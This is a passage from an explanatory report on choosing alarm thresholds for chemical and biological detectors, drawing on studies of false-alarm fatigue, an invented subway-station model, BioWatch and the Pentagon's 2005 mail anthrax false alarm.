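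A detection programme's reputation for false alarms may outlast the false alarms, as seems to have happened with BioWatch. In 2021 the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense still described the programme's false positives as numerous, although according to Homeland Security there had been none for years. The Commission was judging the programme as a whole, not responding to an alarm, so its opinion is evidence about trust rather than compliance.

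Recovery should be slowest when alarms are rare. If an improved detector gives one false alarm a year instead of one a day, operators can notice the drop within weeks. But a detector that had stopped working would also be silent, and silence gives operators no example of a correct alarm. To know whether staff still respond, an owner has to record how long they take to act after each alarm and check whether that time is growing.

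## Setting the threshold when false alarms weaken the response

The standard rule assigns the same penalty to every false alarm and leaves out its effect on the response to the next alarm. A detector protects people only if it sounds and someone responds, so its protection depends on the detection rate multiplied by the probability of a response. Lowering the threshold raises the detection rate, but if false alarms reduce trust, it also lowers the probability of a response.

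### Detector and operator as one system

*Systems with Human Monitors* (Sorkin and Woods, 1985) treats the detector and its operator as a single detection system. Both receive imperfect evidence about the same process, and their errors partly overlap. When the detector sounds an alarm, the operator may examine the data, confirm or reject the alarm, and act.

Designers usually choose the threshold that best balances detections and false alarms for the detector alone, but Sorkin and Woods showed that this threshold does not give the best performance for the detector and operator together. Joint performance depends heavily on how the threshold interacts with the operator's way of monitoring, so they advise designers to consider the operator's workload. They also found that a detector and operator together may reach only a narrow range of detection and error rates.

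Whether this result favours a higher or lower threshold depends on what the operator can add. Wickens and Colcombe draw the lesson that an operator with an alarm may do better than an operator alone only if the false alarm rate is fairly low, which favours a higher threshold. But an operator with time and independent evidence can reject false alarms, which favours a lower threshold, until the alarms become so frequent that each one gets only a glance. A soldier beside an M8A1 had almost no evidence except the horn and could only respond or not, and so contributed only the probability of a response.

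### The station when responses fall off

Suppose that staff at the invented station have no way to check an alarm, and that they respond to each one with probability

1 / (1 + F/100)

where F is the number of false alarms a year. This curve is invented, and nobody appears to have measured one for a fielded detector. It assumes that staff answer nearly every alarm if there is one false alarm a year, half of them if there are 100, and a sixth if there are 500.

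| False alarms a year | Detection rate | Probability of a response | Attacks detected and acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 490 | 91% | 17% | 16% |
| 365 | 90% | 22% | 19% |
| 76 | 80% | 57% | 45% |
| 16 | 67% | 86% | 57% |
| 9 | 61% | 92% | 56% |
| 1 | 42% | 99% | 41% |

A threshold set to detect 90% of attacks leads to a protective response in only 19% of attacks. A threshold that gives one false alarm a year detects less than half as many attacks but leads to a protective response in more than twice as many. The share of attacks that get a response is highest at about 16 false alarms a year.

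The peak comes where the proportional gain in detection equals the proportional loss in response. At 76 false alarms a year, allowing one more raises the detection rate by about 0.1 percentage points, a relative gain of roughly 0.13%. It also lowers the probability of a response by about 0.6% in relative terms, so it does more harm than good.

The best threshold also depends on what false alarms cost. We assume that a false alarm costs nothing if staff ignore it. The next table compares the best settings for three cost ratios, still assuming one attack in 1,000 years.

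| Cost ratio | Best number of false alarms a year if everyone responds | Best number if responses fall off |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9 | 6 |
| 1 million | 76 | 14 |
| 10 million | 490 | 15 |

A hundredfold increase in the cost ratio justifies about 50 times as many false alarms if staff always respond, but only two or three times as many if they respond less often as false alarms increase. Above 16 false alarms a year, lowering the threshold further means that staff act on fewer attacks, so no value placed on human life can justify it.

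### If trust lasts longer

The best setting depends strongly on how quickly staff lose trust. The next table uses a cost ratio of one million. Its first column gives the number of false alarms a year at which staff answer half of all alarms.

| False alarms a year that halve the response | Best number of false alarms a year | Detection rate | Attacks detected and acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 48% | 40% |
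| 100 | 14 | 65% | 57% |
| 1,000 | 49 | 76% | 73% |
| No number does | 76 | 80% | 80% |

An owner who can't tell which row applies should probably lean towards a higher threshold. Suppose the choice is between the second row and the last. If the owner allows 14 false alarms a year and trust never decays, the expected yearly loss is equivalent to 360 false alarms instead of 280. If the owner allows 76 and trust does decay, the loss is equivalent to 592 instead of 439. The second mistake adds nearly twice as much loss as the first.

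Raising the threshold also delays the alarm, because a cloud may take several minutes to reach full density at the inlet. The tables omit this delay. Paté-Cornell (1986), in *Warning Systems in Risk Management*, included it in a model that also accounts for people's memory of earlier alerts. Paté-Cornell's *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation* describes the aim as choosing a level at which people will respond and still have time to do something useful. These two requirements may conflict for masks, which people must put on within minutes. If they do, no threshold is satisfactory, and the owner needs a faster or more selective sensor.

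### Does trust depend on the number of false alarms or on their share?

The station's response curve depends on the number of false alarms staff hear, but in most laboratory experiments people adjusted to the share of alarms that were true. This difference is crucial when attacks are very rare.

Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, worked out how such behaviour affects weather warnings. They begin with the fable, supposing that six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10 when they respond to a warning, and that a wolf would kill three sheep worth $200 each. The boy should then cry wolf whenever the chance of a wolf exceeds 10%, so up to 90% of his warnings could be false. The villagers stopped responding when about two thirds of the warnings had been false, so they were not weighing costs in this way.

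In the simplest version of the model, a forecaster warns when the probability of a storm exceeds p, and all forecast probabilities from 0 to 1 are equally common. The share of storms that come with a warning is then 1 − p². Suppose that the public complies with probability p, because a higher threshold produces fewer false alarms. If protection is very cheap compared with the damage, the forecaster should maximise

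p × (1 − p²)

The maximum is at p = 1/√3, or about 58%. With full compliance, the best threshold would be close to zero. Roulston and Smith note that the UK Met Office used 60% for its early warnings of severe weather, which looks far too high by the standard rule but might make sense if the public is intolerant of false alarms.

They then made high-probability forecasts rarer and varied how quickly compliance fell. Raising the threshold helped most when events were fairly common and users were only moderately intolerant of false alarms. With protection costing 1% of the potential loss, it could cut expected costs by more than half. For rare events and very intolerant users, the saving was under 5%, because such users respond only to nearly certain forecasts, which hardly ever occur for rare events.

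The station is a far more extreme case. If its staff answered the same share of alarms as were real, they would act on fewer than 1% of attacks at any threshold. Raising the threshold enough to cut false alarms from 76 a year to 14 changes the share of alarms that are real from one in 96,000 to about one in 21,000, a difference no employee could notice. A higher threshold can therefore improve the response only if staff react to how often alarms interrupt them. That seems plausible, because they can count evacuations, but no experiment has tested it at such low base rates.

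Roulston and Smith say the link between threshold and compliance is poorly understood. They also point out that people copy their neighbours, so a 57% chance that each commuter leaves could mean that about half the crowd leaves every time, or that everyone leaves on some days and nobody on others.

### The case for a low threshold and a trained response

Many designers would rather keep the threshold low and improve how people respond to alarms. The model supports this view when compliance is steady. Even if compliance is low, the best threshold is then the same as with full compliance, because ignored alarms reduce the detector's benefits and drawbacks in equal proportion. Roulston and Smith obtain the same result. The threshold needs to rise only if extra false alarms reduce compliance further.

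Suppose a standing order keeps staff responding to 90% of alarms, however many are false. With 76 false alarms a year, they would act on 72% of attacks, compared with 57% under the best setting without an order. The expected yearly cost would be 352 instead of 439. The order is better as long as it keeps the response rate above about 78%.

It is unclear whether an order can keep people responding to every alarm for years. Armies have the best chance, since they can drill soldiers and punish refusal, yet some soldiers in the Gulf still switched off their M8A1 chemical alarms. A transport agency can give orders to its staff but not to its passengers. Enforcing the order also means carrying out the full response to every false alarm.

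Wickens and Colcombe defend low thresholds because an alarm that rarely misses leaves the operator free for other work. But most of the alerts in their experiments were true, so the result provides little evidence about alarms whose alerts are almost always false.

Explaining false alarms might also help keep people responding. In *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations*, a briefing note on public warnings, Mackie (2023) advises that people who understand why a false alarm happened will usually respond to the next warning as before. Mackie compares a warning to fire insurance, which is not a mistake just because the house never burns down. However, Mackie distinguishes a single false alarm from repeated ones, and a station with 76 false alarms a year falls into the second category.

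*Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* (Bolton and Katok, 2018) tested a related kind of explanation. Students played 100 rounds of a game in which they could pay for protection or risk losing 100 tokens. In the version closest to an attack alarm, protection cost 75 tokens and was usually not worth buying, so a recommendation to buy it worked as an alarm. Every student who received recommendations knew that following them would earn the most money on average.

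Without any forecast, students bought protection in 22% of the rounds in which they should have. With a plain recommendation, the figure was 62%, and it fell as they experienced more wrong forecasts. Telling another group exactly how the recommendation was calculated did not significantly improve compliance, although it slightly weakened the effect of false alarms. Knowing that a policy is sound does not seem to be enough to keep people following it. Bolton and Katok did not test Mackie's advice to explain the cause of a particular false alarm.

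As with the road-salting forecasts, stating the probability of a loss helped much more, raising the figure to 88%. But in the game, protection was worth buying only when that probability was above 75%, and the station could usually announce only much lower probabilities.

### When an agency warns other people

An agency that issues warnings but leaves the response to others, as Homeland Security does with BioWatch, may be tempted to adjust its warnings to protect its credibility. *Warning Against Recurring Risks*, a *Management Science* paper, models such an agency mathematically. In the model, the agency gets early information about recurring disasters and decides when to warn someone who has none. Its reputation is that person's belief about how accurate its information is. Each warning affects both the immediate response and the agency's future reputation.

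In the model, the agency's best policy depends on its reputation:

- With a low reputation it plays down threats, and it does so more as its reputation improves.
- With a moderate reputation it discloses everything it knows.
- With a high reputation it sometimes exaggerates, and it does so more as its reputation declines.

Some false alarms and some omissions may therefore be deliberate, even though the agency wants people to protect themselves.

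For an agency that sets detector thresholds, playing down a threat corresponds to setting the threshold higher than the evidence and the costs justify, and exaggerating it corresponds to setting the threshold lower. The model suggests that an agency with a record of false alarms has a reason to stay silent about weak evidence. Outsiders would have trouble noticing, because false alarms fall whether the agency raises the threshold to protect its reputation or improves the detector.

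The model fits floods and epidemics better than chemical attacks, because recurring disasters give an agency chances to show the public that its warnings are correct. At a station with one attack in 1,000 years, almost the only events that can change the agency's reputation are false alarms, so its incentive to stay silent may be even stronger than in the model.

Individual officials also have their own reasons to hold back a warning. *Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) found in ten studies with 5,342 participants that people hesitate to warn about unlikely, large-scale risks because they fear looking alarmist and being blamed for wasted resources if nothing happens. An agency that answers for missed attacks but not for false alarms tends to set its thresholds too low, and this fear of blame pushes the other way. One organisation could have both problems, with engineers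 who set the detector to sound often and a duty officer who is reluctant to pass its alarms on.

Setting the threshold in advance and publishing the reasons for it would limit both kinds of distortion. The agency could still raise the threshold to preserve the response to alarms, but it would have to state how much it assumed compliance would fall as false alarms increased, and local officials could say whether that assumption matched their own behaviour.

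### Maker, agency or operator

The manufacturer knows a detector's ROC curve best, at least in laboratory air, but does not know the local background, the threat, the consequences of closing a particular station or how staff respond to alarms. The factory default threshold is therefore only a starting point.

Operators know how they respond and what an alarm disrupts, but experiments suggest that they would not set the threshold well without help. In *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions*, Botzer, Meyer and colleagues report two experiments in which 72 and 57 engineering students chose the threshold for an alarm that marked products as faulty. The students knew how common faults were and how many points they would lose for each kind of error. Some also saw each threshold's predictive values, some saw its detection and false positive rates, and some saw neither.

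The students moved their thresholds in the right direction but not far enough. In the first experiment, the change in costs should have led them to change the likelihood ratio at the threshold by a factor of nearly six, but on average they changed it by a factor of about 1.6. Botzer and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Lehto and colleagues. In that study, people who set their own thresholds performed almost as well as those with an optimal automatic setting, although they moved the threshold in the wrong direction about 30% of the time.

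Students who saw predictive values scored best. Many seem to have aimed for about 95% confidence in one of the alarm's two outputs and at least 80% in the other. That worked because faults were common, affecting 15% to 85% of products. At the station, where attacks are rare, a threshold at which 80% of alarms were real would detect about 0.6% of attacks. Botzer and colleagues expect predictive values to help only when costs are not the main influence on the best threshold, but costs are the main influence when attacks are rare. A station operator might do better seeing the detection rate and the number of false alarms a year.

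Meyer and Sheridan (2017), in *The Intricacies of User Adjustments of Alerting Thresholds*, note that users react strongly to false positives and have difficulty collecting the information they need. Both obstacles would apply at the station. If staff could adjust the threshold and heard only false alarms, they would probably keep raising it.

The agency responsible for the site is best placed to set the threshold, if it also bears the consequences of false alarms or shares the decision with those who do. It can combine the maker's curve with local clean-air readings, intelligence about the threat and a stated ratio of the harm from a missed attack to the harm from a false alarm. Operators can still switch between a few settings the agency has worked out in advance for different threat levels. This gives them most of the flexibility of the "knob" that the DARPA panel wanted, without requiring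 them to find the best setting themselves.

The agency also needs the operators' records to estimate the response curve. At 76 false alarms a year, it could use one year of records to estimate the probability of a response to within about 11 percentage points, if staff decided about each alarm independently of the others. To learn how that probability changes with the number of false alarms, the agency would have to compare sites with different thresholds, or change the threshold at one site and keep counting.

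## Graded alarms and confirmatory tests

A detector with one threshold sounds the same alarm whether a score is just above the threshold or far above it. At the invented station, a score of 5 is about 5,000 times stronger evidence of an attack than a score of 3, but with a threshold of 3, both trigger the same horn and response. The owner can avoid this by giving the alarm several levels, or by running a second test before taking drastic steps.

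### An alarm with several levels

Each response has its own cost ratio. Suppose the station's plan has three steps, and each step's ratio counts only what that step adds to the previous one. The ratios below are invented, and the other figures follow from the threshold rule.

| Step | Cost ratio | Probability of attack that justifies it | False alarms a year | Attacks that reach this level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
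| Shut off the ventilation | 10 million | 1 in 10 million | 490 | 91% |
| Stop people entering and send staff to look | 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 9 | 61% |
| Evacuate and close the station | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | One every 18 years | 22% |

With a single threshold, the owner would have to choose between evacuating needlessly 490 times a year and leaving the ventilation running in 78% of attacks. Graded alarm levels add no information about the air, so the ROC curve stays the same, but they let staff match their response to the strength of the evidence.

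If software shuts off the ventilation automatically, staff do not need to hear the lowest-level alarms. They would then hear roughly nine false alarms a year and, based on the response curve assumed for the station, would answer 92% of alarms.

### Do people use the extra information?

Psychologists use the term "likelihood alarm display" for an alarm that shows how likely the danger is. In 1988 Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested such displays on people who had a tracking task as their main job and, as a second task, judged whether four displayed numbers came from a "signal" or from normal conditions. A simulated monitoring system alerted participants to the likelihood of a signal. Automated monitoring could improve performance on both tasks, and the likelihood displays could help people divide their attention between the tasks. Participants used the likelihood information in their decisions,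 and it did not necessarily add to their mental load.

Later evidence is less favourable. Wickens and Colcombe tested student pilots with traffic alerts and found no benefit from three alert levels over two. Some researchers also worry that people will ignore low-likelihood alerts. At the station, where 78% of attacks never reach the top level, anyone who ignored the lower levels would miss most attacks.

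Giving people a probability instead of a level helped in the road-salting experiment and in Bolton and Katok's game, but participants had to act only when the chance was above 20% or 75%. The results may not apply at the station, where the probabilities are much smaller. Commuters have little experience that would help them tell one in 100,000 from one in 10 million, and both may sound like "no danger".

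A display for staff could compare the probability of an attack with the level that calls for action, for example "five times the evacuation level", instead of showing the probability alone. The action level already accounts for the cost ratio, so staff don't have to judge whether a tiny probability is large enough to matter. The owner should test the wording in drills before relying on it.

### Adding a second test

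A second test provides new information. If the two tests make their errors independently, their likelihood ratios multiply:

Odds of attack after both = odds beforehand × first likelihood ratio × second likelihood ratio

Suppose the station's detector gives one false alarm a day and catches 90% of attacks. An alarm is then 648 times as likely on a reading taken during an attack as on one taken in clean air. A second test passes 95% of real attacks and 1% of false alarms, so a pass is 95 times as likely for a real attack as for a false alarm. An alarm followed by a pass multiplies the odds of attack by about 61,600.

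| | False alarms a year | Attacks detected | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 365 | 90% | 1 in 406,000 |
| Detector and second test | 4 | 86% | 1 in 4,300 |
| Detector alone with a stricter threshold | 4 | 53% | 1 in 6,900 |

Raising the threshold enough to get the same four false alarms a year would lower the detection rate by 37 percentage points, while the second test lowers it by about four.

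The second test also changes the best threshold for the first. If the owner lowers that threshold until the detector alone gives 5,980 false alarms a year, the two tests together give 60 false alarms a year and detect 94% of attacks. At a cost ratio of one million, this is an improvement if each second test costs less than about half a percent of a full false alarm. Staff or a machine would have to run the second test about 16 times a day.

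Designers usually put the cheap, general test first. *Biological Detection System Components* describes a generic detector that acts as a "gateway" by passing on only samples that look biological, which saves supplies for the more specific analysis. But a sample rejected at the gateway gets no further test, so a better second stage cannot catch an attack that the first stage missed.

### When both tests make the same mistake

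The figure of four false alarms a year assumes that the second test's errors are independent of the detector's. If a harmless bacterium that always passes the second test causes 10% of the detector's false alarms, about 40 a year remain, even though the second test removes 99% of the others. A third test with the same weakness would still leave about 37. Even if the bacterium causes only 1% of the detector's false alarms, the number that pass the second test roughly doubles.

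Whether a second test helps depends on how it differs from the first. BioWatch was weak in this respect until 2011 because it used one family of DNA tests for both screening and verification.

| Second test | Errors it can reveal | Errors it may repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Same sample, same laboratory | A chance misreading | Contamination of the sample; near neighbours |
| Fresh piece of the filter, different laboratory | Contamination in the first laboratory | Near neighbours; natural occurrence |
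| Test for a different DNA sequence | Many near neighbours | Natural occurrence; contamination with the agent itself |
| Patients, police information, other collectors | Natural occurrence, in many cases | Errors that reached those sources too |

Shared misses are less harmful than shared false alarms. If the second test fails only on thin clouds that the detector has already missed, the pair still catches 90% of attacks rather than 86%. But a second test that needs a fresh air sample can miss an attack that the detector caught, because a short puff may have blown away by then. A negative result is therefore weak evidence about the air that set off the alarm.

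### The Pentagon's three tiers

The Pentagon has used a three-stage system since 2004. According to the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, cheap particle counters monitor the air continuously and set off an alarm when they register something abnormal. The alarm automatically starts a second device, developed by MIT Lincoln Laboratory, whose genetically engineered cells give off light on contact with certain pathogens. It can detect small amounts within five minutes and covers about as many pathogens as BioWatch. An on-site laboratory then runs confirmatory tests.

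The first two stages measure very different things, so their false alarms should be closer to independent than those of two DNA tests. For example, dust from building work can raise a particle count but is unlikely to make the cells glow. The Commission calls the system effective and far superior to BioWatch, but gives no false alarm frequency or detection rate for any stage. The building also differs from most sites. The National Academies noted that the Defense Department made little use of sensor-based protection elsewhere because it was expensive and most buildings faced a low risk of attack.

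### The Pentagon mail alarm of March 2005

The Pentagon's best-documented false alarm came from its mail screening, which at the time relied on an outside laboratory. GAO's *Mail Security* (2006) reports that on Thursday 10 March, a contractor's staff took swabs from four filters on the table where they opened the mail and sent them to a private laboratory. On Friday afternoon the laboratory reported that one swab was positive for anthrax.

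The contractor was supposed to notify the Pentagon immediately. Its director believed this applied only after a second positive result, and asked the laboratory to test again over the weekend. Early on Monday, Thursday's mail was released from quarantine because of a misunderstanding between two of the contractor's employees. The second test came back positive at about 9:10, after people had begun taking the mail to offices around the building.

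The second positive added little evidence because the same laboratory had retested the same sample. Officials later suspected that cross-contamination there had caused the original positive. If anthrax from elsewhere in the laboratory had got into the sample, every repeat test would also have been positive.

FBI officials who arrived at about 1 p.m. suspected a false alarm because of evidence from outside that sample. Friday's mail had tested negative, though a real release should have left spores in the room. Three of the four swabs were also negative, though the 2001 anthrax letters had shown how widely spores spread. If a release had a 90% chance of reaching each filter independently, exactly one of the four would be positive in fewer than one release in 200. A very small leak might reach only one filter, so a single positive was strong evidence of a false alarm but not proof.

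That afternoon, an alarm sounded on a cabinet that Defense Department staff used to open mail at Skyline, an office complex about five miles away. Someone had phoned to warn them of an unspecified problem with mail from the Pentagon, and they took the alarm as a sign of anthrax. The alarm indicated obstructed airflow, and the cabinet could not detect anthrax. No one on site knew what the alarm meant, and the written procedures did not explain it. Emergency crews closed the complex and decontaminated 45 people.

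The cabinet alarm was about as likely to sound without anthrax as with it (a likelihood ratio of about 1), but officials counted it as a second detection. According to GAO, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended antibiotics for postal workers partly because the two incidents coincided, and more than 160 workers received them.

The Defense Department gave about 889 people a three-day course of treatment before any laboratory in the national network for such tests had confirmed the result. Its health officials said that decisions during the 2001 attacks had come too late and that they preferred to err on the side of caution. That was a good reason to treat the technicians who had screened the mail on Thursday, since they might have breathed in spores four days earlier. The case was weaker for hundreds of others who, in GAO's view, were unlikely to have been exposed before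 Monday morning, because they could have waited a day for a better test at little risk.

Even with a better test, the answer came slowly. *Hazardous Materials Teams Investigating Alarm on Pentagon Reservation* (Rhem, 2005) reported that a Pentagon spokesman hoped for more specific results by Monday evening. The network's preliminary test takes about two hours, but the samples did not reach the federal laboratories at Fort Detrick until 5:30 that afternoon, and officials did not conclude that both alarms were false until Wednesday evening.

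Kelly, Tanielian and colleagues (2009) reviewed the incidents for the department in *The Department of Defense Can Improve Its Response*. They acknowledge that officials arguably made good decisions under the circumstances, but conclude that a well-rehearsed plan would have worked much better. They advise the department to prepare for a period of ambiguity after an alarm.

### Matching the response to the evidence

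One way to act during that period is to take reversible steps that cause little disruption at once, and leave more disruptive ones until the evidence is stronger. BD21's plan followed this order, starting with measures for vents and access and ending with medicines. GAO puts the first steps at about two hours after an anomaly and the medicines at about nine hours.

A response after two hours would come too late to protect most people in a station. Harmless tracer particles spread from a subway station's mezzanine to its platform within minutes in an experiment that James Liljegren of Argonne National Laboratory described in the National Academies' *Strategies for Effective Improvements to the BioWatch System* (2018). Liljegren and Chuck Burrus, a security official at New York City Transit, therefore favoured responding to the first trigger with "low-regret" steps, such as shutting down air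 handlers and slowing or stopping trains in a limited area.

How much regret a response carries depends on how often the alarm sounds. If a missed attack costs $10 billion, the invented station can spend up to about $1,500 on each daily false alarm, which is enough to cover an hour without ventilation. Stopping trains for five minutes would cost about $21,000 if it delayed 10,000 passengers whose time is worth $25 an hour, so that step needs a higher threshold or a quick check first.

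Even a step that causes little disruption can do harm in a real attack. Shutting off the air can stop an agent from spreading through a building, but it may also keep the agent in the room with the people already there. In one of Liljegren's tests, the filters in a building's air-handling system removed about 90% of the particles every hour, which they cannot do with the air off. The owner should use a model or tracer tests to choose the step for each site in advance, because nobody will have time after an alarm.

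New York's transit agency connected its trigger sensors to security cameras so staff could look at the place where a trigger had sounded. This check takes seconds, but its value depends on the agent. If people on the platform look well a few minutes after a nerve agent alarm, that is useful evidence against a dense cloud. It is almost no evidence against anthrax, because symptoms typically take four to six days to appear. A camera can still help with a biological alarm by showing a harmless cause, such as a cleaning crew raising dust.

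The field test is the hardest stage to justify. Its result comes too late to guide decisions about ventilation and, as the Johns Hopkins researchers argued, officials would still wait for the laboratory result before doing anything drastic. On BD21's timetable, the sample also stayed on site for about half an hour for the test before it went to the laboratory. The test's best use may be to dismiss false alarms. A city with one anomaly a day might accept a half-hour delay if most samples then didn't need laboratory analysis, but only if the test rarely dismissed a real attack.

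### Combining different sensors

A confirmatory test runs after the first alarm, whereas sensor fusion combines several measurements into one score before any alarm sounds. Its advantage is that two moderately high readings can together trigger an alarm even if neither would alone.

Suppose the station adds a weaker sensor that measures a different property of the air. Its scores during an attack average 3 standard deviations above its background scores, compared with 4.27 for the original detector. The table shows the detection rate at one false alarm a month when the two scores are weighted to detect as many attacks as possible.

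| Sensors | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| Original detector alone | 64% |
| Both, with independent errors | 90% |
| Both, with a correlation of 0.5 between their errors | 68% |

If the two sensors' errors are independent, the weaker sensor adds 26 percentage points, but it adds only four if the same dust and humidity disturb both. A buyer should ask how good each sensor is and how often both are wrong at once. The owner can measure the correlation between their errors by running them side by side in clean air, but it may be different during an attack.

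DARPA's SIGMA+ programme combines several sensing technologies and algorithms to reduce false positives and detect more real threats, according to the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense. BD21's first algorithm did the same with biological and weather sensors. The software has to learn how the measurements are related, because if it simply multiplies likelihood ratios from sensors that respond to the same dust, it will count the same evidence twice and overstate the probability of attack.

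### What to record and tell people after an alarm

During the 2005 mail alarm, health officials asked how staff had collected the samples and what the laboratory had done with them. According to GAO, the Defense Department could not adequately answer. State and local officials did no better. A review reported by the Washington Times (2005) described a conference call in which 80 participants could speak at will and often passed on outdated information.

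A short record made at the time of each alarm would answer most of these questions:

- the score, the threshold, and the readings before and after the alarm
- the weather, any work nearby, and the detector's recent maintenance and faults
- who took each sample, how they handled it, and which test the laboratory used
- who responded, how soon, and what they closed or handed out
- the cause, or "unexplained" if nobody found one

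The owner can use the fourth item to estimate two inputs to the threshold calculation, the cost of a false alarm and the probability of a response. The other items help engineers find patterns. At the National Academies workshop, the biologist C. Titus Brown suggested analysing BioWatch's false positives together to see whether they cluster by season or wind direction, and using more expensive DNA sequencing to identify the organisms behind some of them. Staff can sequence a sample later only if they have kept part of it. BioWatch laboratories cut each filter into quarters and test one, which leaves material for a later test or a different laboratory.

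Isbell describes how a BioWatch contractor investigates the causes of problems and sends laboratories detailed results every week and a summary every month. The people who have to respond to an alarm need a much shorter explanation of what set it off, what has been done about the cause, and whether it is likely to happen again. They should also be told if the cause is unknown, because a reassuring guess that later proves wrong would make the next explanation harder to believe.

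Officials should also notify other agencies before they hand out medicines. The mail contractor waited for a second result before telling the Pentagon about the first, and so lost a weekend when better laboratories could have tested the sample while the mail was still in quarantine. In April 2005 the Defense Department and four other federal bodies signed an agreement that requires them to notify the FBI and the health and homeland security departments within one to two hours of a high-confidence positive. A Homeland Security official told GAO that such a result triggers only the notification, and that agencies would wait for confirmation before acting.
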